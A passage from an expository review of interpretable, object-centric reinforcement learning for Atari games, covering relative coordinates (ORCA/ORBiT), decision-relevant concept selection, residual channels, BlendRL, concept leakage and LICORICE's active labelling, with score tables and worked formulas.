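Here p is the object's position and a is the anchor's. A constant shift doesn't change velocities either. The policy therefore receives the same input and must give every action the same probability as before.

If the anchor has a heading, as a car does, ORCA also rotates the coordinates so that the anchor always faces the same way. If the whole scene turns by an angle α, the anchor's heading also turns by α, so ORCA's rotation cancels the turn and the coordinates stay the same. In the Atari games, the player's object has no meaningful heading, so ORCA only subtracts the anchor's position.

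The main benefit of using positions relative to the player should be that the agent has less to learn. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal rows and collects objects such as cauldrons. When a cauldron is just to the player's right, the player should make the same move in every row. The cauldron's absolute coordinates differ from row to row, so an agent that uses them has to learn this move several times instead of once.

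ORCA stores one displacement per object, so it needs far fewer numbers than a full set of pairwise relations. Subtraction gives the other displacements. If the ball is at (−36, −26) relative to the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is at (−124, −28), then the ball is at (88, 2) relative to the opponent's paddle. But the list omits the screen position of the anchor, here the agent's paddle. An agent in Pong therefore could not determine how far its paddle is from the top wall unless the list included something that never moves. Derstroff and colleagues argue that most games have fixed objects that can serve as landmarks.

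### Scores in 13 games

The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games using object states that OCAtari extracted from RAM. They trained every agent with PPO for 40 million frames and repeated each training run five times.

The researchers compared two kinds of network. The simpler one takes all the objects as one long vector in a fixed order. The other, a transformer, handles each object as a separate item and learns how strongly each should influence the processing of the others. It then averages the results, so neither the order nor the number of objects matters. The researchers call the transformer with relative coordinates ORBiT.

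| Agent | Interquartile mean of human-normalised scores | Score lost on shifted screens | Score lost with shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | About 0% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates (ORBiT) | 1.10 | About 1% | About 0% |
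| Pixel agent | 0.69 | 88% | Not applicable |

Relative coordinates helped both networks but helped the transformer much more, raising its 95% confidence interval from 0.51–0.58 to 1.04–1.16. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the transformer can combine the relative positions of individual objects more flexibly, while the simple network still has to learn from one fixed vector.

The individual games show a less uniform picture:

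| Game | Simple network, absolute | Simple network, relative | ORBiT | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 748 | 1,658 | 1,511 | 1,644 |
| Amidar | 255 | 347 | 195 | 578 |
| Asterix | 1,226 | 1,265 | 213,542 | 2,800 |
| Boxing | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| Breakout | 131 | 193 | 330 | 205 |
| Freeway | 31 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Frostbite | 516 | 288 | 261 | 285 |
| Gopher | 2,611 | 6,808 | 7,985 | 1,149 |
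| Kangaroo | 4,344 | 3,756 | 3,526 | 6,188 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,399 | 3,643 | 2,449 | 3,907 |
| Pong | 18 | 18 | 13 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 367 | 488 | 513 | 735 |
| Tennis | 8 | 22 | 18 | −6 |

ORBiT has the best overall score, but the pixel agent has a higher average in eight of the 13 games. In some of those games, such as Alien and Boxing, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. ORBiT's lead comes from Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis, where it wins by large margins. Its Asterix score is about 20 times that of the transformer with absolute coordinates, which averaged 10,848. Even with the interquartile mean, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the transformer's larger gain mainly to a few games, including Asterix.

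ORBiT's average is lower than that of the same transformer with absolute coordinates in two games, Pong and Kangaroo. In Pong, it scores 13 against 18. The researchers suspect that the missing absolute position makes Pong harder, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the simple network scores 18 with either kind of coordinates. Ye and colleagues' seven concepts also leave out the paddle's height on the screen, yet they are enough for perfect play. In Kangaroo, the difference is due to one unusually good run of the transformer with absolute coordinates.

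### When positions match pixels

These results can be reconciled with the OCAtari team's finding that plain absolute positions do about as well as pixels. For the simple network, the overall gap between the two is small (0.62 against 0.69) and depends heavily on the choice of games, so a set of eight games could easily show a tie or a clear win for either side. Absolute positions match pixels in Pong, Boxing and Freeway, have a higher average in Frostbite, Gopher and Tennis, and do worse in the other seven games.

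Missing information, such as the walls and pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, may explain some of the losses, including those in Alien and Amidar, which are also maze games. Yet ORCA, which adds no information to the object state, raised the simple network's score in Alien from 748 to 1,658, level with the pixel agent, and closed most of the gap in Ms. Pac-Man. So much of the problem in these two games was the form of the coordinates. Relative coordinates helped the simple network less in Amidar and Space Invaders, where the pixel agent stayed well ahead.

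The comparison also depends on how strong the pixel agent is. Delfosse and colleagues' pixel agent averaged 790 points in Kangaroo after 20 million frames, while Derstroff and colleagues' averaged 6,188 after 40 million. An object-state agent with 4,344 points would far outscore the first but fall well short of the second.

Training length is only one reason for such differences. Delfosse and colleagues also trained pixel agents for 20 million frames in an older version of the Atari environment. Those agents averaged 13,297 in Kangaroo. In Asterix they averaged 10,433, compared with 2,127 in the newer version. The newer version randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The agents in the older version also learned from clipped rewards (rewards limited to a fixed range), while the others didn't.

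### Shifted screens and shuffled lists

Derstroff and colleagues also changed the input after training, without retraining the agents. In the first test, they shifted the picture by trimming part of its empty border and shifted the object coordinates by the same amount. They could do this in only 10 of the 13 games, because Freeway, Frostbite and Kangaroo fill the whole frame.

Although the game itself had not changed, the pixel agent's average score in Pong fell from 17 to −19, and the simple network with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −9. With relative coordinates, the same network stayed at 18, and ORBiT rose from 13 to 14. The stability of the relative agents was expected because their input is identical by construction, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements the algebra correctly. The other agents' lower scores are more informative because they show how closely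 those agents' policies depended on the court's exact position on the screen.

The same dependence could cause trouble when the source of the object positions changes. If a new detector places every object two pixels further left than the old one, an agent with absolute coordinates receives inputs it hasn't trained on, while an agent with relative coordinates receives the same inputs as before. Relative coordinates don't help if the detector misplaces only some of the objects.

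In the second test, the researchers shuffled the list of objects. For the simple network, the meaning of a number depends on its place in the vector, so after shuffling, the slot for the ball might contain a paddle. With either kind of coordinates, the network's average Pong score fell from 18 to −21, the worst possible. The transformers were unaffected because each object carries its own type label. The problem doesn't arise in OCAtari, which always lists objects in a consistent order, but it could with a detector that returns them in an arbitrary order.

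### The choice of anchor

Derstroff and colleagues built a small game called Tag to test how much the anchor matters. The player must catch a moving target in a square arena that also contains five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear elsewhere. All objects have a heading, so ORCA rotates the coordinates as well as shifting them. The score is the number of catches in 500 steps.

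| Coordinates | Catches by the transformer | Catches by the simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Absolute | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Coordinates measured from a fixed landmark resist shifts just as well as coordinates measured from the player. But because the landmark never moves, its coordinates differ from absolute ones only by a constant change of origin and direction, and agents using them did about as badly as agents using absolute coordinates. The large gain in Tag therefore comes from describing the scene relative to an object that matters to the decision, rather than from resistance to shifts. Measuring from a distractor is even worse than measuring from a landmark, since every other object seems to swing around whenever the distractor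 turns.

With the player as anchor, the transformer also worked with numbers of distractors not used in training, making 21.9 catches with none and 22.5 with ten. The researchers couldn't test the simple network with ten because it has only nine slots for objects.

For now, a person has to choose the anchor for each game, and it isn't always the player's object. In a simulated table football game, the agent controls eleven figures, so the researchers used the ball as the anchor. ORBiT learned to play this game well and conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals to the same transformer with absolute coordinates.

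ORCA also requires the anchor to be present and correctly located at every step, and Derstroff and colleagues assume a perfect object detector. If the anchor were the paddle and a less accurate detector placed it three pixels too low, every other object would appear three pixels too high.

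## Which concepts are enough to play

A set of concepts is enough for a game if an agent that receives only those concepts can play as well as one that receives the whole state. The set fails when two states need different actions but have the same concept values. For example, a Pong agent that receives positions but no velocities can't tell a falling ball from a rising one, so it will often move its paddle the wrong way.

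Some confusions between states are harmless. If the ball will arrive below the paddle in either 9 frames or 12, the paddle should move down in both cases, so an agent that can't tell them apart will play almost as well. Judging a concept set therefore requires measuring how much each confusion hurts play.

### Measuring the cost of confusion

Raman and colleagues use action values for this. They define the Q-distance between two states as the largest difference in Q for any single action:

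D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error, ε, of a concept predictor g is the largest Q-distance between two states with the same concept values:

ε(g) = max of D(s, s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′)

If ε is 0, the concepts only merge states in which every action is worth the same, so the agent loses nothing. For larger values, the researchers use a 2016 theorem by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman about treating groups of states as one:

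V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V\* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c is the value of the best policy that uses only the concepts.

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay, move left or move right. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing for other steps. Their results match a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state.

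The best policy stays in states 1 and 3, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 2 or 4, it moves to a neighbouring state, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values are:

| State | Stay | Move left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Now suppose the agent can have only one concept. The concept "Is the state's number even?" merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The states in each pair have identical action values, so ε is 0, and the agent gets the best possible average return of 9.5.

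"Is the state's number divisible by 3?" separates state 3 from the other three states but doesn't distinguish among them, so the agent must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Staying would trap it in states 2 and 4, so its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. It therefore leaves state 1, where staying would be better. If it moves right, its returns from states 1 to 4 are 9.1, 9, 10 and 8.19, an average of about 9.1.

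For this concept, ε is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380. The largest actual loss is 0.9, and no policy in this game can earn more than 10.

The bound is even looser with the discount factors typical of Atari. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 200, while Pong scores span 42 points, from −21 to 21. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, ε would have to be 0.00005 or less. Raman and colleagues say a tighter bound is hard to obtain and that the squared term is standard in this kind of theory.

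A concept set with a large ε can still be good. For example, the next point is discounted less when the ball is 5 frames away than when it is 25 frames away, so the two states have different action values even if the paddle should move down in both. The theory is more useful as a guide to choosing concepts, because it gives a reason to prefer those that separate states with different action values. Experiments are needed to test whether this produces good agents.

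### Choosing concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues turned this principle into an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). It chooses at most k concepts from a list of candidates:

1. Train an ordinary agent without concepts, and a network that estimates Q.
2. Let the agent play for 200,000 steps, and group together states that agree on every candidate concept.
3. Calculate the Q-distances between the groups.
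4. Find the k concepts that leave the smallest total Q-distance between groups they fail to separate. These concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs with different best actions, or slightly fewer if that is impossible.
5. Train a new agent that uses only these concepts.

In the four-state ring, "even" separates every pair of states with different action values, so its total in step 4 is 0. "Divisible by 3" does not separate state 1 from states 2 and 4, so its total is 1.9 + 1.9 = 3.8. DRS therefore chooses "even".

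The researchers prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver still took less than ten minutes in each environment, partly because the agents encountered few distinct combinations of concept values.

The original formulation also requires DRS to separate pairs strictly in order of their Q-distance. The researchers prove that DRS finds the lowest possible ε for k concepts if it meets this requirement and doesn't use the 75% rule. They dropped the requirement in their experiments because it was too strict and lowered scores in CartPole. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which minimises a total rather than the largest Q-distance.

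DRS also needs an unreadable agent before it can choose concepts for a readable one, but the unreadable agent doesn't have to be fully trained. In MiniGrid, 100,000 steps of training were enough for DRS to choose a set of concepts that led to the best possible score.

### Allowing for misread concepts

An agent that estimates its concepts from the screen will sometimes get them wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no concept differs between two states and its predictor has accuracy δ. The predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability:

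δ² + (1 − δ)²

When two states differ in a concept, a predictor with 95% accuracy has a 90.5% chance of keeping them apart, and one with 85% accuracy has a 74.5% chance. If the states differ in two concepts, each predicted with 85% accuracy, the chance that at least one keeps them apart is 1 − 0.255² = 93.5%. A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, uses these probabilities, so it can choose overlapping concepts to reduce the effect of prediction errors.

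The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In Pong, a single misjudged ball position can change the answers to several threshold questions at once, so overlapping concepts may offer less protection than the calculated amount. Raman and colleagues also prove that no selection method can protect against the worst case. Even very accurate predictors can merge the two states with the largest Q-distance if their errors fall on those states.

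### Results in five environments

The researchers compared DRS with three simpler methods. One chooses concepts at random, one prefers concepts that are true about half the time, and one prefers concepts that best account for differences in Q. Each method could use a quarter of the candidates. They repeated every experiment six times. The table gives DRS's lead over the best simpler method.

| Environment | Concepts used | Lead with true concept values | Lead with predicted values | Lead after correcting half the concepts |
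|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 of 12 | 159% | At least 58% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 11 of 44 | 28% | Best or level | 87% |
| Pong | 57 of 228 | None: DRS did poorly | Best or level | 4% |
| Boxing | A quarter | 5% | Best or level | 0.5% |
| Glucose control | A quarter | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |

In MiniGrid, the chosen concepts show where the advantage comes from. DRS chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which the two non-random alternatives left out. Without this information, an agent can't reliably choose between turning and walking forward. DRS also chose concepts for the agent's position and whether the door was open, but none for the horizontal position of the key or door.

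A large lead doesn't mean the agent plays well. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole agents with two concepts scored at most 38. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight situations, and agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77. Ye and colleagues' agents got a perfect score using the four exact numbers these concepts are based on.

Accuracy also matters. CartPole agents scored at most 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate. An accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid, but not for good play in Pong or glucose control. The number of concepts may partly explain the difference. If errors were independent, an agent with 57 concepts at 95% accuracy would receive about three wrong answers per frame, and every answer would be right in only 5% of frames. With MiniGrid's 11 concepts, every answer would be right in 57% of frames. In Pong, an agent can also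 lose a point through a single mistake as the ball arrives.

For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced a random half of the predicted concepts with their true values during play. In every environment except CartPole, they had trained the predictors less to leave more errors to correct. The 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing are DRS's leads over other selection methods after this correction, not the improvement from the correction. The researchers do report that improvement for CartPole, where correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's score by 7% and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

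The poor result in Pong with true values is harder to explain. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS chose cope better with uncertainty, but this doesn't explain why those concepts did poorly when there was none. Their theory of correction assumes that if one concept set beats another at some level of accuracy, it still does so at lower levels, but in Pong the ranking changed.

Finally, the researchers applied DRS to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. DRS selected the same 112 of 312 attributes that people had earlier selected for this task, and with 80 attributes it came within 0.6% of the manual set's performance. The method that gives priority to attributes true about half the time also selected the same 112, so this test provides little evidence about whether using decisions helps.

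### What a list of positions leaves out

DRS can only choose from the candidate concepts it receives. It groups states that have the same value for every candidate, so it can't detect a distinction that none of the candidates capture. A person has to notice such missing distinctions, and lists of object positions leave out several.

The clearest example of an omitted concept is the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man. OCAtari treats them as background because Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small elements that the player can interact with. Leaving the walls out makes learning harder, but it doesn't necessarily make different states look the same, because the walls don't move. An agent that knows its position on the screen can learn by trial and error which directions are blocked at each junction.

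The absence of pellets from the object lists is a more fundamental problem. The player and ghosts can be in the same places whether the remaining pellets are all on the left or all on the right. The player should go in opposite directions in these two cases, but the object lists are identical. More training can't solve this unless the agent has some way to remember where it has been.

Timers can cause the same problem. In Alien, collecting a pulsar lets the player kill aliens for a short time. With an alien two steps away, the player might attack just after collecting the pulsar but should flee just before its effect ends. Positions alone don't distinguish these cases. OCAtari describes time counters in the console's memory as mostly irrelevant, which may be true of many games but not of situations like this one.

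Kangaroo is different because OCAtari does list its ladders and platforms. What the list lacks is the route. The player has to climb from the bottom floor to a child at the top, and the ladders are at alternating ends of the floors. Delfosse and colleagues wrote this route into a reward for their SCoBots, using a formula for the floor number:

floor = (y − h − 16) / 48, rounded up

Here y is the player's vertical position and h is the player's height in pixels. The top floor is 0 and the bottom floor is 3. If y is 148 and h is 24, the result is 2.25, which rounds up to 3. The reward encourages the player to move right on odd floors and left on even ones.

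An agent given only the horizontal distance to the child could not distinguish floors that require opposite moves. The SCoBots also received the player's vertical position, which identifies the floor. With the extra reward, they completed the level. The positions were sufficient here, but a person had to supply the route.

Removing concepts to simplify an agent can create new gaps in what it observes. In Kangaroo, the SCoBots' filter for nearby objects can leave out the ladder when a monkey and a coconut are closer.

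### Adding concepts or a route planner

The most direct remedy is to add the missing concept. In Kangaroo, adding a floor number takes one line of code. For Alien, a designer could add "time since the player collected the pulsar", which the agent could calculate by watching the screen. Reading the remaining time from the console's memory would be easier, but could give the agent information that a human player doesn't have.

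A maze takes more work. The papers on OCAtari and SCoBots both suggest, but do not test, using A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map. It could produce concepts such as "the shortest route to the nearest pellet starts by going left".

Someone would need to provide a map for each game, and OCAtari's developers had not found a suitable way to represent the mazes. A planner would also make part of the decision. A policy that goes left because the planner outputs "left" is easy to read, but most of the explanation is then in the planner, which is hand-designed rather than learned.

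### A residual channel beside the concepts

Designers can also let the agent pass on information that has no name. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a residual channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that goes to the action selector along with the concepts:

policy(s) = f(g(s), r(s))

The network learns for itself what to put in r(s). This approach was tested in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders try to tag them first. Only the defenders learn. The agents receive the robots' positions, velocities and orientations, not images.

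The full set has five concepts: whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' relative orientation and position. The version with a residual channel has only the first three, so the channel has to supply the rest.

| Defenders' network | Wins, two robots per team | Wins, three robots per team | Wins, five robots per team |
|---|---|---|---|
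| Five concepts | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Three concepts | 23% | 27% | Not reported |
| Three concepts and residual channel | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% |

The residual channel recovered about half of what the agents lost when the researchers removed the two concepts. But the results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in the two-robot game.

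The channel's main drawback is that correcting the agent's concepts may not improve its play, as Zabounidis and colleagues found when they moved the two-robot agents from simulation to real robots. The five-concept agent won only 25% of its games, but 95% when the researchers continually replaced its concept values with the correct ones. The agent with a residual channel won 10% without correction and none with it. With only 20 games, that is a difference of two wins, but correction clearly didn't help this agent as it had helped the other.

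This is probably because the errors that mattered were in orientation and position. When the researchers corrected only the other three concepts in the five-concept agent, it won 20% of its games. The agent with a residual channel passes information about orientation and position through unlabelled numbers that nobody can correct.

Zabounidis and colleagues tried to stop the channel from duplicating the concepts by removing correlations between the two. This method is limited because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. For example, if a ball is equally likely to be above or below the centre of the screen, its height relative to the centre can have no correlation with the square of that height, even though the square shows how far the ball is from the centre.

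Delfosse and colleagues left such a channel out of their SCoBots to keep them understandable. Other researchers continue to develop the idea, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

### Mixing readable rules with a neural network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, kept the concepts and the unlabelled information in separate policies. One policy applies readable rules to object states, and the other is an ordinary neural network that receives pixels. The agent mixes their action probabilities:

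policy = β × neural policy + (1 − β) × rule policy

The weight β is between 0 and 1 and changes from moment to moment. In Kangaroo, additional readable rules raise β when a monkey or coconut is close and lower it when nothing is nearby.

The rule policy works with degrees of truth. Suppose "the player and the ladder are on the same floor" has a truth value of 0.9, "the player is right of the ladder" has 0.8, and "the player is on the ladder" has 0.3. If all rules have a weight of 1, the agent multiplies the conditions of each rule:

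- Go left if the player is right of a ladder on the same floor: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Go up if the player is on a ladder on the same floor: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

If these are the rule policy's only actions, converting the scores to probabilities gives about 61% for left and 39% for up. Suppose a monkey is close, β is 0.8, and the neural policy gives 90% to punching and 10% to going left. The mixture is then 72% punch, 20% left and 8% up.

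GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. The prompts already described each rule in plain English, including when to go left, right or up in Kangaroo, so the language model mainly translated human knowledge into code. The researchers left out rules for punching monkeys, shooting enemies and jumping over barrels, so the neural policy had to learn these skills.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
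|---|---|---|---|
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Rules only | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| Pixel agent | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| SCoBot | 4,050 | 2,411 | 427 |

The rules-only agent, NUDGE, used the same rules as BlendRL, so its low scores show how much those rules leave out. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The rules cover divers and oxygen but not shooting. The pixel agent learned to shoot sharks but never refilled its oxygen, while BlendRL could do both.

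The comparison in Kangaroo may not be fair. Shindo and colleagues report that their version of the game turned off falling coconuts, repeated the first stage and randomised the starting position. The scores they give for the pixel agent and SCoBot are identical to those in the earlier SCoBots paper, which doesn't mention these changes. The pixel agent's 790 is also far below what pixel agents averaged in the older version of the environment.

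Seaquest is a better test because the researchers list no changes to it. BlendRL's human-normalised score there was 95% with a human reference score of 4,425. With the SCoBots paper's reference of 20,182, it would be about 21%.

This design makes the agent hardest to interpret when enemies are near. A person can read why it walked towards a ladder, but the explanation for a punch or a dodge is mostly a heat map made afterwards. In Seaquest, where more enemies appear as the score rises, BlendRL relied increasingly on its neural policy as training progressed.

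BlendRL also depends on good object detection, although half of it works from pixels. When the researchers randomly hid between 10% and 50% of the objects from trained agents, scores fell considerably. If the detector misses a monkey, the blending rules can leave the rule policy in control, and that policy has no rule for monkeys.

### Concept leakage

An agent can also make up for missing concepts through concept leakage, without its designer knowing. Suppose a Pong agent receives no velocities, but its predictor outputs a ball height of 84.2 when the ball is falling and 83.8 when it is rising. Both values round to the correct height of 84, but the agent can infer the ball's direction from the decimals.

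Such an agent might play Pong very well, and a person would wrongly conclude that positions are enough to play it. If other information also passes through the concept layer, a high score doesn't show that the concept set is sufficient.

The risk depends partly on how the agent learns. If the predictor and action selector learn together to increase the score, training can lead the predictor to encode extra useful information in its outputs. If the predictor learns only to match concept labels, training does not encourage this, but the outputs may still contain extra information.

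There are several ways to look for leakage:

- **Substitute true values.** If the score falls when the agent receives perfect concepts, it may have been using something else. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* describes a test of this kind for teams of agents.
- **Round the values.** In the Pong example, rounding to whole pixels would remove the ball's direction.
- **Try to recover a hidden quantity.** A researcher could train a separate network to predict the ball's direction from the concept layer. If it does better with the predicted values than with the true positions, the predicted values contain extra information.
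- **Train a new action selector on true values.** If it plays equally well, the concepts are sufficient without leakage.

The score can fall after substituting true values even without leakage, because an action selector that learned from slightly wrong values may handle exact ones badly. In Zabounidis and colleagues' simulated games, however, the five-concept agents won as often or slightly more often when they received correct values, so they probably didn't depend much on leaked information.

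The risk of leakage differs between Atari agents. In the main experiments, SCoBots had no learned predictor that could hide information. Ye and colleagues' Pong predictor passes on whole categories, not decimals. Their seven Pong concepts are enough to play without leakage, since agents given the true values played perfectly.

Raman and colleagues' agents are more exposed to leakage because their action selector receives the predictor's raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and the paper doesn't test for it. A score for "Ball Velocity X < −1" might rise steadily with the ball's speed, giving the agent something close to the speed itself. This could help explain why the concepts DRS chose in Pong did poorly with true yes-or-no values but did comparatively well with predicted ones. The simpler methods received raw scores too, so it isn't clear that DRS would benefit more. Rounding the scores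 and repeating the experiment would test this.

Researchers also don't know how the bottleneck's form affects leakage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation partly about concept bottlenecks, raises the question of whether arranging the concepts as a graph would cause enough leakage to defeat the bottleneck's purpose.

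## Learning to see concepts from labelled frames

A pixel agent can use a set of concepts only if it can work out their values from the screen. The most direct approach is to train the concept predictor on labelled frames, which are screen images paired with the correct value of every concept. The frames come from the agent's own play.

Ye and colleagues use a predictor with three layers of image filters, followed by a layer that outputs the concept values. The action selector is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units.

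### Joint training

Early concept-based agents learned their concepts and their policy at the same time. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents that play team games and act only on their own concept estimates. If two of them collide, a person can compare the estimates and see which agent misjudged its teammate's position.

Zabounidis and colleagues call their version a concept policy model. Its training minimises a combined loss:

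L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ L_C(θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much those errors count.

The concept loss is the sum of the errors for the individual concepts. It uses squared error for continuous concepts and focal loss for discrete ones. Focal loss is a classification loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence, which helps it learn rare values. For example, if an opponent is within tagging range in only 2% of frames, a network that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time, and without this weighting the easy frames would dominate the loss.

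Because both losses adjust the same network, the reward also changes the concept predictor, which brings a risk of concept leakage.

Joint training also needs a label for every frame the agent encounters. Zabounidis and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, and a function in the simulator supplied the labels. Ye and colleagues adapted the method to single agents that learn from images. Their version used 1 million labels in DynamicObstacles, 4 million each in CartPole and DoorKey, 10 million in Pong and 15 million in Boxing. The agents reached at least 97% of the best possible reward in every environment, with almost no concept errors.

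Labelling 10 million Pong frames at one per second would take a person 116 days without a break. But these totals are the lengths of the training runs, so they don't show that joint training needs that many labels.

### Why early labels mislead

Labelling frames only at the start and training the predictor once saves labels, but those frames come from an agent that can't play yet. In CartPole, a beginner drops the pole almost at once, while the cart is still near the centre. A good agent keeps the pole up for 500 steps, during which the cart can drift to positions missing from the early frames. In DoorKey, a beginner rarely opens the door, so few early frames show it open.

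The problem can also sustain itself. If the predictor misjudges unfamiliar frames, the policy can't improve in those situations, and the agent may never produce the frames needed to correct the predictor.

### How LICORICE chooses its labels

LICORICE, Ye and colleagues' method, splits its label budget equally over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The current agent plays, and the algorithm keeps a random sample of the frames as candidates.
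2. The algorithm picks the most informative candidates and requests their labels.
3. It trains the concept predictor on all the labels collected so far.
4. It freezes the predictor and trains the action selector with PPO.

Each new round starts with a better agent, so the new labels cover the situations that better play leads to. Freezing the predictor also removes one cause of leakage, since the reward can no longer change the concept values.

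The first step samples frames at random because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling two neighbours wastes a label. The algorithm keeps each frame with a probability of 1 in 50 in CartPole and 1 in 10 elsewhere. In Pong, a round collects 4,000 candidate frames, which takes about 40,000 steps of play, and can label up to 1,000 of them.

To pick among the candidates, the algorithm trains an ensemble of five separate concept predictors on the existing labels and compares their answers. Where all five agree, another label would probably add little. For a discrete concept, the disagreement about a frame s is the share of predictors that don't give the most common answer:

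α(s) = 1 − max over c of (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c]

N is the number of predictors, gᵢ(s) is the output of predictor i, and the square bracket is 1 if that output is c and 0 otherwise. If three predictors predict that the ball is at 80, one at 81 and one at 95, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

For a continuous concept, the algorithm uses the variance of the answers around their mean, μ(s):

α(s) = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (gᵢ(s) − μ(s))²

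Suppose the five estimates of the pole's angle are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.04 and their variance is 0.00055. The outlier at 0.08 accounts for most of the variance.

In Pong, the algorithm requests labels for 200 frames with high disagreement, retrains the five predictors from scratch, and repeats this until it has used the round's 1,000 labels.

The discrete formula doesn't measure the size of a disagreement. Predictions of 80, 80, 80, 81 and 81 also score 0.4, although they are nearly the same. Ye and colleagues tried a measure based on the entropy of the votes instead and found essentially no difference, but they tested it only in DynamicObstacles, where no concept has more than four values. The size of a disagreement matters more in Pong, where a predicted position can be off by one pixel or by a hundred.

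Boxing and Pong need one more step at the end. An action selector that has learned from several poor predictors in a row can get stuck, so the algorithm trains a new selector from scratch on the final predictor. A penalty keeps the new selector's action probabilities close to the old one's, because the new selector might otherwise lead the agent into situations that the labels don't cover.

### Rewards and concept errors

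Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with simpler ways of using the same number of labels. Each table cell gives the reward as a percentage of the reward an agent gets with true concept values, followed by the concept error in brackets. The error is the share of wrong values, except in CartPole, where it is the mean squared error. Results are averages over five training runs.

| Environment | Labelled frames | LICORICE | First frames of play | Random early frames | Joint training, 1 to 15 million labels |
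|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 100% (0.02) | 23% (0.10) | 34% (0.07) | 100% (0.01) |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% (5%) | 46% (46%) | 89% (27%) | 100% (0%) |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% (0%) | 79% (1%) | 98% (2%) | 97% (0%) |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% (5%) | 87% (32%) | 96% (14%) | 100% (0%) |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% (24%) | 98% (54%) | 94% (60%) | 100% (0%) |

LICORICE earned about the same reward as joint training with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. The contribution of its careful choice of frames to this reduction varies a lot between environments. In CartPole the choice is essential. The randomly chosen frames there also come from early in training, because keeping one frame in 50 uses up the 500 labels within about 25,000 of the 4 million training steps. In Pong, an agent can label only its first 5,000 frames and still earn 98% of the reward.

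Pong also shows that an agent can earn a high reward with inaccurate concepts. With 1,000 labels, LICORICE earned 99% of the reward even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. The researchers raised the budget to 5,000 labels to bring the error below 25%, but this hardly changed the score. Even then, the error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

An agent can play well with so many wrong values partly because a Pong value counts as wrong if it misses by a single pixel. The action selector also learns from the predictor's output, so it can adjust to consistent mistakes, although a person who reads the values would be misinformed. (Raman and colleagues' Pong agents, which used threshold concepts, still played poorly at 95% accuracy, so an error rate means little without knowing how the concepts are defined.)

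In Boxing, any position within 5 pixels of the label counts as correct, so the 5% error there is not comparable with the 24% error in Pong, and boxers may be no easier to locate than the ball.

The simulators supplied all the labels in this experiment, although Ye and colleagues describe it as one with perfect human annotation. Each label covers every concept in a frame, so 5,000 Pong labels contain 35,000 values, including the paddle's jerk. More realistically, human annotators would mark the positions in each frame, with some mistakes, and a program would calculate the other values.

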